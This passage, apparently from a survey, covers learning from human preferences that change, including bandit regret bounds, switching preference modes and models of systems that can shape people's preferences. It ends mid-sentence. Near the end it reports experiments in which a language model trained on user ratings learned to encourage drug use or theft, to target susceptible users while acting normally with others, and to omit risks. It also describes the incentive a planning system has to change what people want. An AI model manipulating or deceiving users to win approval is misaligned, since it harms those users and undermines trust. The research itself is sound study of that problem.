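$$P^{+} = \begin{pmatrix} \tfrac12 & \tfrac12+\epsilon & 1 \\ \tfrac12-\epsilon & \tfrac12 & \tfrac12+\epsilon \\ 0 & \tfrac12-\epsilon & \tfrac12 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad P^{-} = \begin{pmatrix} \tfrac12 & \tfrac12-\epsilon & 0 \\ \tfrac12+\epsilon & \tfrac12 & \tfrac12-\epsilon \\ 1 & \tfrac12+\epsilon & \tfrac12 \end{pmatrix}.$$

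In P⁺, option 1 is best, option 2 second and option 3 worst. P⁻ reverses the order. In each round, a fair coin flip decides which table applies, and the learner doesn't see the result. The number ε is smaller than 1/√T.

Option 2 is always safe because it trails the best option by only ε. Always choosing it would fall short by less than √T in total, so there are no significant shifts. Options 1 and 3 are each best half the time and worst the other half, when they lose by a margin of 1/2.

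But the learner cannot tell from the answers which option is safe, because every answer is a fair coin flip whichever options it offers. Option 1 always beats option 3 under one table and never does under the other, so on average it wins half the time. Its chance of beating option 2 is ½ + ε under one table and ½ − ε under the other, which also averages one half, and the same is true of options 2 and 3.

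The learner's offer in each round has two places, so there are 2T places in all. Each place that goes to option 1 or 3 adds 1/8 to the loss on average, because the option is the worst half the time, it then loses by one half, and each place makes up half of the round's loss. If a learner loses less than T/8 in total, options 1 and 3 take fewer than T places, so option 2 takes more than T.

Swapping the labels of options 2 and 3 makes option 3 the safe one. The answers are still fair coin flips, so the learner behaves exactly as before and gives more than T places to option 2. That option now switches between best and worst, so the learner loses more than T/8. Every strategy therefore loses at least T/8 in one of the two cases. Over 10,000 rounds with three options, that is at least 1,250, while √(KT) is about 173.

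This is consistent with the guarantees for rare changes, because here the table in force and the best option both change in about half of all rounds. With L ≈ T/2 and K = 3, the bound √(KLT) is about 1.2T, which is more than any learner can lose. The construction is closer to the preference noise that Keswani and colleagues simulated than to Marta's single, lasting reversal.

### Two conditions that restore the guarantee

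The construction works because option 2 is close to each of the others in every round, while options 1 and 3 are far apart. Suk and Agarwal rule out such cases with two conditions, which must hold in every round. Write δ(a, b) for the margin of a over b, and suppose a is preferred to b and b to c. *Strong stochastic transitivity* requires a to beat c by at least as much as it beats b and at least as much as b beats c:

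$$\delta(a,c) \ge \max\{\delta(a,b),\, \delta(b,c)\}.$$

The *stochastic triangle inequality* limits how much larger that margin can be:

$$\delta(a,c) \le \delta(a,b) + \delta(b,c).$$

P⁺ meets the first condition but not the second, since its margins are ε, ε and ½. Suk and Agarwal show that the first condition is also necessary, using another pair of tables that meets only the second and still forces a loss in proportion to T. In these tables, options 2 and 3 each beat option 1 by ε, while one of them beats the other with certainty and a coin decides which. Option 1 is safe, but the learner can't find that out, because comparisons of options 2 and 3 are fair coin flips on average, and comparisons with option 1 differ from fair flips by only ε, which is too little to detect in T rounds if ε is small enough.

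With both, it can judge options against a temporary benchmark. For any options b and c,

$$g(c) \le 2\,g(b) + \delta(b, c),$$

where g is the best option's margin, as before.

If option b is never much worse than the best option, and option c is never much worse than b, then c can't be much worse than the best option either. The learner can therefore evaluate c without knowing which option is currently best.

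Bradley-Terry preferences always satisfy both conditions. Let x be the reward gap between a and b, and y the gap between b and c, neither of them negative. The gap between a and c is then x + y. A reward gap z gives a margin of f(z) = σ(z) − ½, which increases with z, so f(x + y) is at least as large as f(x) and f(y). That is the first condition. For the second, the logistic function gives

$$f(x+y) = \frac{f(x) + f(y)}{1 + 4f(x)f(y)} \;\le\; f(x) + f(y),$$

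because the denominator is at least 1. With two gaps of 1, for example, each margin is 0.23, and the margin between a and c is 0.38 instead of 0.46.

The second condition needs the function that turns reward gaps into probabilities to flatten out as the gap grows, as the logistic does. Kleine Buening and Saha write that the conditions hold for any symmetric, increasing function, which is slightly too broad. For example, if the function gave ½ + ε for a gap of 1 and certainty for a gap of 2, rewards of 2, 1 and 0 would produce P⁺ exactly.

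A crowd may break the conditions even if each person in it follows the Bradley-Terry model. Suppose a third of annotators strongly prefer A to B to C, a third B to C to A, and a third C to A to B. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each two thirds of the time, so there isn't even a best option. A learner can instead rank options by *Borda score*, the chance of beating a randomly chosen opponent. Suk and Agarwal (2024) extended the theory of changing preferences to Borda scores in *Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits Under a Weighted Borda Criterion*.

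### What following changes costs in practice

METASWIFT, the algorithm from Suk and Agarwal's 2023 paper, pairs its current candidate with a random active option in every offer. With K options, it has only K comparisons to estimate at any time, compared with about K² for ANACONDA. It replaces the candidate when another option would have beaten the sequence of past candidates by a large enough total, so it never has to rank all the options. Like ANACONDA, it rechecks dropped options in random replays. With 100 options, its rate is ten times better than ANACONDA's.

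Suk and Agarwal simulated 10 options with Bradley-Terry preferences for 50,000 rounds and shuffled the ranking at each change. They repeated this 50 times and compared both algorithms with Interleaved Filtering, which is designed for fixed preferences, and with offering options at random.

| Average dynamic regret | No changes | Four changes |
|---|---|---|
| METASWIFT | 3,048 | 3,346 |
| ANACONDA | 4,863 | 5,331 |
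| Interleaved Filtering | 140 | 14,142 |
| Random offers | 18,688 | 18,684 |

Four preference changes made Interleaved Filtering's loss about 100 times larger. If the changes were evenly spaced, offering options at random would have lost about 15,000 after the first change, so the algorithm did hardly better than random from then on. The changes barely affected METASWIFT's loss, but when preferences never changed, it lost 22 times as much as Interleaved Filtering because it keeps rechecking bad options that haven't improved.

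The proved bounds are much weaker than these results. METASWIFT's full bound includes an unspecified constant and the cube of log T. Even if the constant were 1, the bound for ten options and four shifts would exceed the largest possible loss until about 40 billion rounds.

MASTER, which can turn many kinds of stationary learner into an adaptive one, has the same problem. *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?* (Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli, 2024) proves that MASTER's tests for change can't trigger unless the run lasts at least 1.24 billion rounds. Its regret bound is uninformative for runs shorter than 4 × 10¹⁴ rounds. In the paper's simulations of ordinary bandits with abrupt changes, methods with standard change-detection tests consistently did better than MASTER. The rates are therefore a good guide to how difficulty grows with the number of options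 or changes, but not to how many answers a real system needs.

### Beyond a short menu

The results so far treat every option separately, so learning that Marta dislikes one fast route reveals nothing about another. With 1,000 options and one change, √(KLT) falls below the largest possible loss only after 8,000 rounds, even ignoring constants and logarithms. A chatbot has far more than 1,000 possible replies and faces a new prompt each time, so it has to generalise from features that replies share.

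For feature-based rewards, the number of features d takes the place of the number of options. The bound for discounted preference bandits is of this kind and, like that of the untuned DEX3.S, grows in proportion to the number of changes. *Revisiting Weighted Strategy for Non-stationary Parametric Bandits and MDPs* (2026) studies yes-or-no feedback whose probability follows the logistic function, as it does in a Bradley-Terry comparison. One version of the method sets its discount factor to

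$$\gamma = 1 - \max\left\{\frac1T,\ \sqrt{\frac{P_T}{dT}}\right\},$$

where P_T is the total distance the parameters travel. This is almost the formula for non-stationary DPO, and again the learner has to know how much change to expect. Discounting did better than restarting in the paper's simulations, but those used slow drift, where there is no clear moment to restart. The guarantee that Son and colleagues prove for non-stationary DPO also covers varied prompts, though it concerns a single evaluation at the end and not the sum of losses along the way.

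*DARLING* (2026), which combines change detection with reinforcement learning, says that discounting and sliding windows typically need this advance knowledge. Detecting changes and restarting is meant to avoid that need. However, the framework isn't designed for comparisons, which give a robot less information per round than numerical rewards do.

Reinforcement learning adds a further difficulty, because what the learner offers now can affect the situations it meets later. *From Dueling Bandits to Episodic MDPs* gives the closest result for comparisons, with preferences that may change arbitrarily between episodes. With S situations, H steps per episode and T episodes, the best achievable regret over long runs is of order

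$$(H^3 S K)^{1/3}\, T^{2/3}.$$

If the pair didn't affect what came next, the rate would be smaller by a factor of H^{1/3}, where H is the number of steps in an episode. For 10 steps, that factor is about 2. The rate is higher when the pair does affect later steps because the most informative comparisons may lead to bad situations for the rest of the episode. To measure an option's Borda score, the learner has to compare it with random opponents, including poor ones.

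This regret is static, however, because it compares the learner with the best fixed policy over all episodes. A system could meet the guarantee and still ignore a reversal, like the robot that always offered Marta the fast route. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) limits the total deviation in preference probabilities when several imperfect sources supply the comparisons. This offers a way to tolerate unreliable feedback but doesn't show how to follow a person whose preferences have changed.

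The dynamic regret bounds also don't get tighter when a learner can remember earlier preferences. If Marta switches ten times between two familiar preferences, the bounds include all ten changes, and an algorithm that restarts after each change searches the whole menu again, although it has seen both preferences before.

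## When people switch between a few recurring preferences

Someone who drives patiently in light traffic may become impatient behind a slow car, then relax once the road clears. A learner that restarts at every change deletes the answers the driver gave while patient, shortly before they become useful again.

Suppose a semi-autonomous car sometimes asks this driver whether to overtake or wait. The driver chooses to overtake with probability 10% when patient and 90% when impatient, and the mood changes every 20 answers. Even a learner that restarts at exactly the right moment never has more than 20 answers, so the standard error of its estimate never falls below about 7 percentage points. A learner that sorts the answers by mood has about 200 for each mood after 400 questions, so its standard error is 2 points. A learner that discounts older answers at 0.95 does worse than either, because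 its estimate of the probability of choosing to overtake swings between 31% and 69%. It favours the wrong choice for the first seven answers after every switch.

A driver's irritation can outlast the slow car, and a learner can't always see what caused it, so a single reward function with traffic as a feature may not cover both cases.

### The switching model

A *preference mode* is one of a few reward functions that a person switches between. There can be far fewer modes than stable segments. For example, ten switches between two modes produce eleven segments. *Non-Stationary Off-Policy Optimization* (2020) makes this distinction for systems such as search engines, where a user's intent may alternate between news and shopping.

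The learner keeps a belief about which mode the person is in. With bᵢ(k) for the probability of mode k after answer i, and A_jk for the chance of moving from mode j to mode k between two answers, the update is

$$b_i(k) \;\propto\; P\big(q_i \mid r^{(k)}\big) \sum_j A_{jk}\, b_{i-1}(j).$$

The sum accounts for a possible switch between modes since the last answer. The other factor gives more weight to modes that predicted the new answer well, using the Bradley-Terry formula with each mode's rewards.

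If the driver in the earlier example has a 0.95 chance of staying in the current mode between answers, and the initial belief that the driver is impatient is 0.05, allowing for a switch raises that belief to 0.05 × 0.95 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.095. If the driver then chooses to overtake, the odds of impatience rise by a factor of 9 and the belief becomes 0.49.

| Answer | Belief in impatience before the answer | After it |
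|---|---|---|
| Overtake | 0.095 | 0.49 |
| Overtake | 0.49 | 0.90 |
| Overtake | 0.86 | 0.98 |
| Wait | 0.93 | 0.61 |
| Wait | 0.60 | 0.14 |

Two contrary answers are enough to reverse the car's belief in either direction. If the second answer had been "wait", the belief would have dropped back to 0.10, so a single mistaken answer does little harm.

A long history doesn't slow the detection of a switch. The Bayesian learner with two hypotheses and no allowance for change needed nearly 200 answers to detect Marta's reversal. In the car's model, the chance of a switch keeps the belief in the other mode above 0.05 before every answer, however long the driver has been patient. Even with a 0.999 chance of staying in the same mode, four contrary answers in a row would be enough to detect a switch. A false switch also does little harm, because the car keeps what it learned about the old mode and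 can return to it after an answer or two.

This assumes the learner already knows the modes. *Latent Bandits Revisited* (Hong, Kveton and colleagues, 2020) studies that situation in recommender systems, where a company can learn the possible types of user from old data and then only has to work out which type it is serving. Its methods have lower regret than standard ones when there are fewer types than options. *Non-Stationary Latent Bandits* (2020) extends the idea to a hidden state that changes over time. The learner draws a state at random from its current belief and acts as if it were true, so it occasionally acts on less likely states. Both papers use rewards for single options instead of comparisons.

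When the modes are unknown, the learner has to identify them and sort the answers among them at the same time. It can start with a rough guess at each reward function, then alternate between calculating how likely each answer is to belong to each mode and refitting the reward functions with those probabilities as weights. An answer with a 90% chance of coming from the impatient mode gets a weight of 0.9 in fitting the impatient reward function and 0.1 in fitting the patient one.

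### Learning the modes from comparisons

If the learner ignores the order of the answers, it can't distinguish a driver who is impatient half the time from one who is indifferent. The order helps because a driver with a 0.95 chance of staying in the same mode gives matching consecutive answers 79% of the time, compared with 50% for an indifferent driver.

In *Active Learning of Reward Dynamics from Hierarchical Queries*, Basu, Bıyık and colleagues (2019) designed their questions to reveal such switches. Each question begins with a clip that sets the mood, such as one of another car cutting in aggressively. The person then picks between two continuations. A second comparison starts from the end of the one they picked, so the answers show how one experience affects the next choice.

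The learner estimates a separate set of reward weights for each mode and a rule for moving between them. In the version they tested, with two modes, the chance of being in mode 1 depends on the features φ of the previous clip, and the chance of picking clip A over clip B averages over the modes:

$$P(\text{mode } 1) = \sigma\big(\alpha \cdot \varphi(\text{previous clip})\big), \qquad P(A \succ B) = \sum_{k=1}^{2} P(\text{mode } k)\, \sigma(w_k \cdot \Delta).$$

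Suppose a person chooses to block a merging car 90% of the time in the competitive mode and 10% of the time in the cooperative mode. If a clip of an aggressive driver makes the competitive mode 82% likely, the person chooses to block about 75% of the time. If a calm clip makes that mode 18% likely, they do so about 25% of the time. One fixed reward function can't explain both figures if the person compares the same two continuations after each clip.

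The full model also lets a designer specify which switches are plausible, such as from defensive to neutral but not directly from defensive to aggressive. The tested version treats all switches alike, so the previous mode affects the next one only through the clip the person picked. It has no equivalent of the driver's 0.95 chance of staying impatient, and leaving out that persistence seems unrealistic for a mood.

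In simulations, the algorithm learned both modes and the switching rule. It used five driving features, including speed and distance from other cars, and chose from 10,000 randomly generated questions. Active querying sped up learning for one of the two modes, and the algorithm learned a mode faster when the simulated user spent more time in it. It also worked when the simulated users gave noisy answers, though the switching rule took longest to learn. Those runs lasted up to 2,000 layered questions, each with two comparisons, which is far more than most drivers would answer.

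The study with ten real people didn't find two distinct modes. The average rewards under each person's two learned reward functions differed by only 6 to 12%. Participants gave higher ratings to driving based on the learned weights than to driving based on altered or random weights, so the algorithm had learned something about what they liked. But which of the two learned reward functions they preferred didn't depend significantly on their supposed mode, and they didn't rate driving based on a single learned reward function for comparison.

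Basu and colleagues suggest that legal driving leaves little room for differences and that their simulator may not have made anyone angry. The choice of questions may also have contributed, because the algorithm picked those expected to rule out the most candidate reward functions. In Bıyık's later comparison, this rule tended to produce pairs that people could hardly tell apart. The study shows that the method can learn acceptable driving, but gives little evidence that it can follow a real person's changes of mood.

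### Learning the modes from behaviour

More recent work on switching rewards mostly observes behaviour instead of asking for comparisons. Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026), in *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, address a weakness of the simple switching model, which ignores everything before the current mode. Frustration and tiredness build up, so the chance of a switch may depend on a longer history. Their method, PRISM, uses a small neural network that reads the history so far and gives each mode a weight f. It then combines that weight with the probability π of the observed action under each mode's reward function:

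$$P(\text{mode } k \text{ at step } i) = \frac{f_i(k)\, \pi_k(a_i \mid s_i)}{\sum_j f_i(j)\, \pi_j(a_i \mid s_i)}.$$

If the network gives a weight of 0.3 to pursuing a goal and 0.7 to giving up, and the observed action has a probability of 0.6 under the first mode and 0.1 under the second, the chance that the agent is still pursuing the goal is 72%. Training alternates between calculating these chances and refitting the network and the reward functions. Replacing π with a Bradley-Terry probability would extend the method to comparisons, but Sheng and colleagues tested it only on behaviour.

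Sheng and colleagues first simulated an agent on a 5 × 5 grid whose chance of giving up on its goal rises by 15 percentage points with each barrier it hits, to a maximum of 90%. PRISM predicted the agent's behaviour best, with a simpler switching model close behind. They write that PRISM also had the lowest error in valuing behaviour under both modes, but in their results a method with one fixed reward function had a lower error for the goal mode (2.06 against PRISM's 2.40). That method's error for giving up was higher (6.74 against 5.60).

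They then applied PRISM to ten thirsty mice exploring a maze in the dark. It found three modes, which they interpreted as seeking water, going home and exploring. On new data, PRISM typically assigned a probability of 52% to the move a mouse actually made, compared with 48% for the best earlier method and 42% for PRISM with only one mode.

Prediction accuracy alone doesn't establish how many modes there are. With six modes, the figure for the mice rises to 59%. On recordings of people controlling robot arms, predictions also kept improving up to six modes, the largest number tested. Sheng and colleagues reported four modes (approaching or leaving an object, grasping it, carrying it and idling) because the segments became too short to interpret with five or more. These are useful divisions of a task, but a person who closes a gripper and then lifts a cup has hardly changed what they want.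 PRISM needs the complete record before it can start, so in its present form it couldn't detect during a drive that the driver had just become impatient.

Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, look for the fewest switches that can explain the behaviour, so they don't have to choose the number of modes in advance. Without such a rule, a reward function that changed at every step could explain any behaviour. Their algorithm works backwards from the end of the record, extending each stretch for as long as one fixed reward function can explain it and then starting a new one. They prove that this gives the smallest possible number of switches and that the computing time stays manageable as the problem grows.

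The algorithm found all five switches in simulated 50-step episodes when it was given the agent's exact behaviour in every situation. When it had to estimate that behaviour from examples, it needed eight million episodes to find all five. It found 3.5 on average with one million episodes and 1.1 with 200,000. The switches also came at the same steps in every episode, which is hard to arrange with a real person, who lives through each change once. The method minimises the number of switches rather than the number of different reward functions, so it doesn't favour an explanation in which an old preference returns.

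*Learning What Matters Now* (Cao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that adjusts its own priorities without using comparisons or a person's behaviour. The method, Dynamic Preference Inference, gives the agent separate scores for goals such as progress, safety and saving energy. The agent uses its recent history to form a belief about how much each goal should count. It then draws eight sets of weights from this belief and acts on the set with the highest predicted total score. The weights vary continuously, so the agent is not limited to a fixed list of modes.

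In a simulated maze with sudden deadlines, hazards and energy shortages, this adaptive agent reached the goal in 59% of episodes, while agents with fixed or hand-written priorities almost never did. An agent trained only to succeed did so more often, both in the maze (61%) and in a simpler task about waiting in a queue (47% against the adaptive agent's 40%). But the success-only agent's total scores were much lower in both tasks, so the adaptive agent's advantage was that it better balanced success with the other goals.

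The larger problem for preference learning is that the agent treats weights as more plausible when they give its own situation a higher score, and nothing connects those weights to what a person wants. In Cao and colleagues' queue example, an agent short of time gives fairness less weight and pushes in. A household robot that used this method could stop giving weight to the glass cabinet because being careful had become harder, even though Marta's preference had not changed.

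### Adding a preference without losing the old one

To reuse old preferences, a learner has to update its reward model without damaging what the model has already learned. *FLoRA* calls this damage *catastrophic reward forgetting*, as when the robot learned to avoid one side of a drawer but got worse at closing it. A few new comparisons cover only a small part of what a robot might do, but fine-tuning on them changes the reward for its other behaviors too.

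The proposed remedy freezes the old reward model and trains a small correction to each layer of it. If W₀ is the layer's original table of weights, the new one is

$$W = W_0 + BA,$$

where B is tall and narrow and A is short and wide. For a layer with 256 inputs and 256 outputs, W₀ has 65,536 entries. With the width of 16 used in the experiments, B and A have 8,192 between them, so there is much less for a few comparisons to distort. B starts at zero, which means that the corrected model initially gives exactly the same rewards as the old one.

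The simulated tests covered six tasks, each with two amounts of data, ranging from 20 to 400 comparisons. Robots trained with the correction did better on the original task than fine-tuned robots in all twelve cases. In the button-pressing test with 200 comparisons, for example, they scored 1,044 on the original task, while the fine-tuned robots scored 210. The robots trained with the correction followed the new preference better in only eight of the twelve cases, so protecting the old task sometimes made the new preference harder to learn. Each result is an average of five runs, which often varied widely.

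A test with a real four-legged robot is easier to interpret. The robot could already follow a person, and the new comparisons were used to train it to stay on one side of that person. SURF, another method in the test, generates extra training data from the comparisons.

| Results over 20 trials | Low-rank correction | SURF | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed the original task | 65% | 75% | 10% |
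| Nearly hit the person | 10% | 40% | 20% |

SURF's higher completion rate reflects two more successful trials out of 20, but it also had six more near-collisions. A program gave the answers in both the simulated and the real tests, though *FLoRA* reports that having the researchers answer instead made no difference on the real robots.

Because the old weights stay frozen, removing the correction restores the old reward model exactly. A system could therefore store one correction for each mode and choose between them using its belief about the current mode. The paper leaves combining several corrections to future work, and warns that a small correction may not be enough when the model has to change a lot. Its tests also added a preference to an existing task rather than reversing a preference. Marta's robot still has her old answers, so it could instead train on old and new data together.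 This did about as well as the correction in several of the simulated tasks, but for a reversal the robot would need to know which answers belong to which mode.

Tests of updating should measure whether a learner keeps the estimates that still hold as well as whether it changes the outdated ones. *WASP* (2026), which studies how language models can adapt to individual users, has a good design for this. A simulated user first shows whether they like or dislike each of several film genres. Later ratings reverse some of those preferences and confirm others. They leave out the remaining genres, for which the learner should keep its original estimates. This design would expose a learner that restarts, because it would fail on the omitted genres, as well as one that never updates and so fails on the reversed genres.

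Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy argue that people's preferences usually change rapidly for a while and then settle, rather than returning to earlier ones. They simulated this by gradually inverting the ratings of three quarters of their users over three rounds of data and keeping the new preferences fixed for another seven. Selective forgetting finished 3.6 points ahead of a learner that never explored. No user went back to their old preferences, so remembering them gave no advantage in this test. But storing an old reward model takes little space, so a learner should probably keep the model when it's unclear whether the preference will return.

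### A preference outside the known set

A switching learner has to attribute every answer to one of its modes. This is harmless if the new preference is close to an existing mode. Suppose Marta's robot has a speed mode and a care mode that each predict her taps with 90% confidence, and she now prefers the careful route only 70% of the time. The robot will usually settle on the care mode. It will overestimate how strongly she prefers the careful route but choose the right route.

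Suppose instead that her grandson is asleep and she wants whichever trip is quieter. The quieter clip shows the fast route half the time, so the robot keeps switching between speed and care and never infers that she wants quiet. If her taps alternate between the two routes, the probability it assigns to speed swings between 24% and 76%.

The robot can detect this by checking how well it predicts her answers. With a 0.95 chance of staying in a mode, the robot's average loss per answer should be about 0.45 when its two modes are right. If her choice of route looks random, the loss rises to about 0.85, worse than the 0.69 it would get by predicting 50% every time. A high loss over 20 or 30 answers means the model is missing something.

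*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) builds a similar check into the belief by having the robot estimate both what the person wants and how well its best explanations fit the person's input. For comparisons, this would replace the Bradley-Terry probability with σ(βΔr), where Δr is the reward gap and β the estimated confidence. If one mode explains the answers well, β is high and the belief concentrates on that mode. If none does, β falls towards zero and the belief stays spread across all of them, so the robot doesn't become sure of the wrong one. The paper tested the idea with people guiding a real robot arm, including cases where the robot's hypotheses left out what they cared about.

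Low confidence could also mean that Marta is tired, which the robot can check by repeating a few questions. If she consistently picks the quieter clip, her answers follow a rule the robot hasn't learned. It can then start a third mode without changing the other two, but no set of weights will capture what she wants unless the robot has a feature for noise. The quickest way to find that missing feature may be to ask her why she chose the clip.

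## Which preference to follow after a change

Suppose Marta explains her choice, and the robot now knows exactly what she wants today. The adaptive methods described so far would act on that preference. Non-stationary DPO, for example, tries to learn the person's current reward function. But more answers of the same kind can't settle whether the newest preference is the right one to follow.

The argument for following the newest preference has three premises:

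1. The system should serve the person.
2. The person's present preference is the best guide to what serves them.
3. Their latest answers reveal that preference.

All three premises seem true of Marta. Her new answers are consistent, she can give a reason for them, and she would presumably give the same reason next week. Each premise can be false for other people.

### Four harder cases

Someone who usually weighs price, location and noise when choosing a hotel comes home exhausted and picks the cheapest one every time. These answers may not reveal a real preference for cheap hotels. A system can follow the latest preference while treating answers only as evidence of it, giving the tired ones little weight and asking again in the morning. But this requires the system to recognise tiredness, which it often can't. Keswani and colleagues note that when people in the kidney study came to rely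 on fewer features, they may have been tired or may have reached a settled view. The simpler preference may still be worth following if tiredness lasts, as it may for a year for the parent of a newborn, because it is the one they live with in the meantime. This seems reasonable for hotels but much less so for deciding who gets a kidney.

A person's present preference may not be the best guide when it comes from a craving. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) describe Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that request and order fast food. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) warns that assistants that see only users' choices may satisfy short-term goals at the expense of long-term well-being.

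The defender can say that Alice is an adult and may cancel her instructions, since otherwise an assistant could hold her to one resolution for the rest of her life, or that she still wants to be healthy, so her present preference includes the resolution as well as the craving. But the second reply redefines "preference" as what Alice would endorse on reflection, which a comparison between two meals doesn't measure. A sensible compromise might be to let her cancel her instructions at any time, effective the next day, because most cravings would pass by then and a real change of mind would probably last.

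Suppose a keen hunter spends a year reading and arguing about animal suffering and becomes a vegetarian. Most people would want his assistant to stop suggesting venison. But this change would have dismayed him a year earlier, and the goal of serving him doesn't determine whether the assistant should follow his earlier or his current preferences. Some philosophers doubt that there is a rational way to decide. As Carroll and colleagues summarise the debate, Edna Ullmann-Margalit questioned in 2006 whether anyone can be rational about a decision that changes the self, because it also changes the basis for judging it. Krister Bykvist proposed considering how each person we might become would evaluate their own life, which works only if we can trust those future judgements.

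A defender of following the latest preference can answer that only the man as he is now has to eat the meals. A more persuasive answer is that he changed his mind through reflection, for reasons he understands. But if a blow to the head had turned him vegetarian, his preference would be just as recent, so this answer depends on how the preference came about, and the latest comparisons don't contain that information.

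Finally, suppose a news app keeps showing Bob conspiracy videos. He dislikes them at first, but after a few months he asks for more. The app now gets its good ratings from a preference that it helped to create, so Bob's approval is weaker evidence that it serves him. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) calls this "preference laundering". A defender of the app can fairly reply that friends, books and advertisements also shape what people want, that no app can avoid having some effect, and that overruling Bob would be paternalistic. Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025), in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, expect such effects to grow as people form lasting relationships with personalised AI systems.

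Adaptive learning could make Bob's case worse. His original answers are the best record of what he wanted before the app changed him, but discounting would soon give them very little weight, and a restart would discard them.

### A model in which the system can change the person

Carroll and colleagues devised a formal model for such cases. An ordinary Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning, has states, actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and one reward function. Their *Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process*, or DR-MDP, adds the person's mental state θ, which covers anything that affects how the person evaluates events, including beliefs and emotions. The rule

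$$\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$$

gives the chance of each new situation s and mental state θ after the system takes action a. Every mental state has its own reward function, R_θ(s, a, s′). An abrupt change of preference is a jump in θ. The change-point models in earlier sections treated such jumps as outside events, but here the system's own actions can cause them.

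A person in one mental state can also evaluate what happens while they are in another. Bob might now give a terrible score to a future in which he happily watches conspiracy videos, but in that future he would give it a high score. Carroll and colleagues call a problem *normatively ambiguous* if no single policy is best by every reward function the person could come to have. The designer then has to choose which scores to use.

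In each round of their version of Bob's story, the system can either show him conspiracies, which makes him a believer by the next round, or do nothing, which returns him to his original state. The original Bob scores doing nothing at 10 and a conspiracy at −100, while the believer scores them at −100 and 100. The table applies their eight candidate objectives to ten rounds that begin with the original Bob.

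| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Never show | Always show | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Bob as he is in each round | 100 | 800 | Always show |
| Final | Bob as he is at the end | 100 | 1,000 | Always show |
| Initial | Bob as he was at the start | 100 | −1,000 | Never show |
| Natural shifts | Bob as he would have been without the system | 100 | −1,000 | Never show |
| Constrained real-time | Bob in each round, but the system may not alter how he develops | 100 | Not allowed | Never show |
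| Myopic | Bob now, for the next round only | 10 | −100 | Never show, unless he already believes |
| Privileged | A version of Bob that the designer picks | 100 or −1,000 | −1,000 or 1,000 | Depends on the version |
| ParetoUD | Every version must do at least as well as under inaction | Allowed | Not allowed | Never show |

Under the real-time objective, the first video has a reward of -100 and the other nine have a reward of 100 each, for a total of 800. The final objective applies the believer's preferences at the end to the whole history, so even the first video has a reward of 100.

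The myopic objective comes closest to following the latest preference. It leaves the original Bob alone. But if a friend convinced him of conspiracy theories, the system would keep showing him conspiracy theories, even though doing nothing for one round would bring the original Bob back. The initial objective has a similar problem if Bob is already a believer when the system starts. Retraining wouldn't necessarily help, because he would ask for conspiracy theories again.

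### The incentive to change people

The real-time objective scores each moment by the preferences the person has at that moment, which gives a system that plans ahead a reason to change those preferences. Turning Bob into a believer scores −100 in the first round, 110 less than the 10 from doing nothing. Each later round then scores 90 more than doing nothing would, so the change raises the total score if the interaction lasts at least three rounds.

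Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for a simplified world with two reward functions, no randomness and a change that the system can't undo. Suppose the person's long-run average score can be higher after the change than it could ever be without it. If the system plans far enough ahead, every policy that is best under the real-time objective will change the person. The original person's objections lower the total score by a limited amount, while the gains after the change keep adding up. This can happen without any intent to manipulate, because training favours whatever behaviour scores best.

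Planning only one step ahead removes this incentive but can create others. In another of the paper's examples, clickbait scores higher now but makes the reader disillusioned with later recommendations. A myopic system shows the clickbait, while one that plans further ahead accounts for the disillusionment and avoids clickbait.

Language models have shown behaviour of this kind in experiments with simulated users. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, repeatedly trained a small model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users played by language models. The model soon learned to encourage users who wanted to take drugs or steal, because those users rewarded encouragement. When only 2% of users would reward such replies, the model learned to recognise those users from their background and behaved normally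 with everyone else. Using another model to filter out harmful training conversations helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others.

Most of these results concern flattery and lies rather than lasting changes in what people want. The closest test of such a change involved users unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The model learned to leave out the risks, which made users more likely to go ahead, and those who did gave higher ratings later in the conversation. Williams and colleagues call the simulation unrealistic because they designed it so that users who chose the harmful action had a good experience.

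Estimating the latest preference from existing answers, as non-stationary DPO does, gives a system no incentive to change people's preferences. That incentive appears when training also rewards the system for answers people give later, after its behaviour has influenced them. Under simplifying assumptions, Carroll and colleagues match current methods to the objectives they analyse. Recommender systems that use reinforcement learning to increase engagement resemble the real-time objective. Standard RLHF for chatbots resembles the final objective if each piece of text in a reply counts as a step, because people judge the reply after it has affected them. If the whole reply counts as one step, RLHF resembles the myopic objective.

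### Why no objective works everywhere

Following the initial preference would protect the original Bob, but it can make other people miserable. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he will hate it if he becomes one. Under the initial objective, the assistant pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, although as a poet he scores every round at −10. Under the final objective, it pushes him into poetry but lets him stop in the last round, so that he regains his old ambition before judging the result, and approves. Under the real-time objective, which did badly with Bob, the assistant leaves Derek alone.

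A cleverer formula may not help either. In a third story, Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She dislikes nudges when tired, but once she has energy, she wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired again. The scores and the effects of each action are the same as in Bob's story, so no rule that uses only those numbers can nudge Diana but leave Bob alone, even if someone thinks it should. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that one might prefer to leave Diana alone too, out of respect for her autonomy, and that a fuller description might distinguish the cases, but they doubt that designers could supply all the relevant information in practice.

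Averaging over the different versions of a person is another option. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew has proposed a theory of this kind, in which a decision-maker gives each past, present and future self a weight. If the believing Bob has weight w and the original Bob 1 − w, the ten-round totals are

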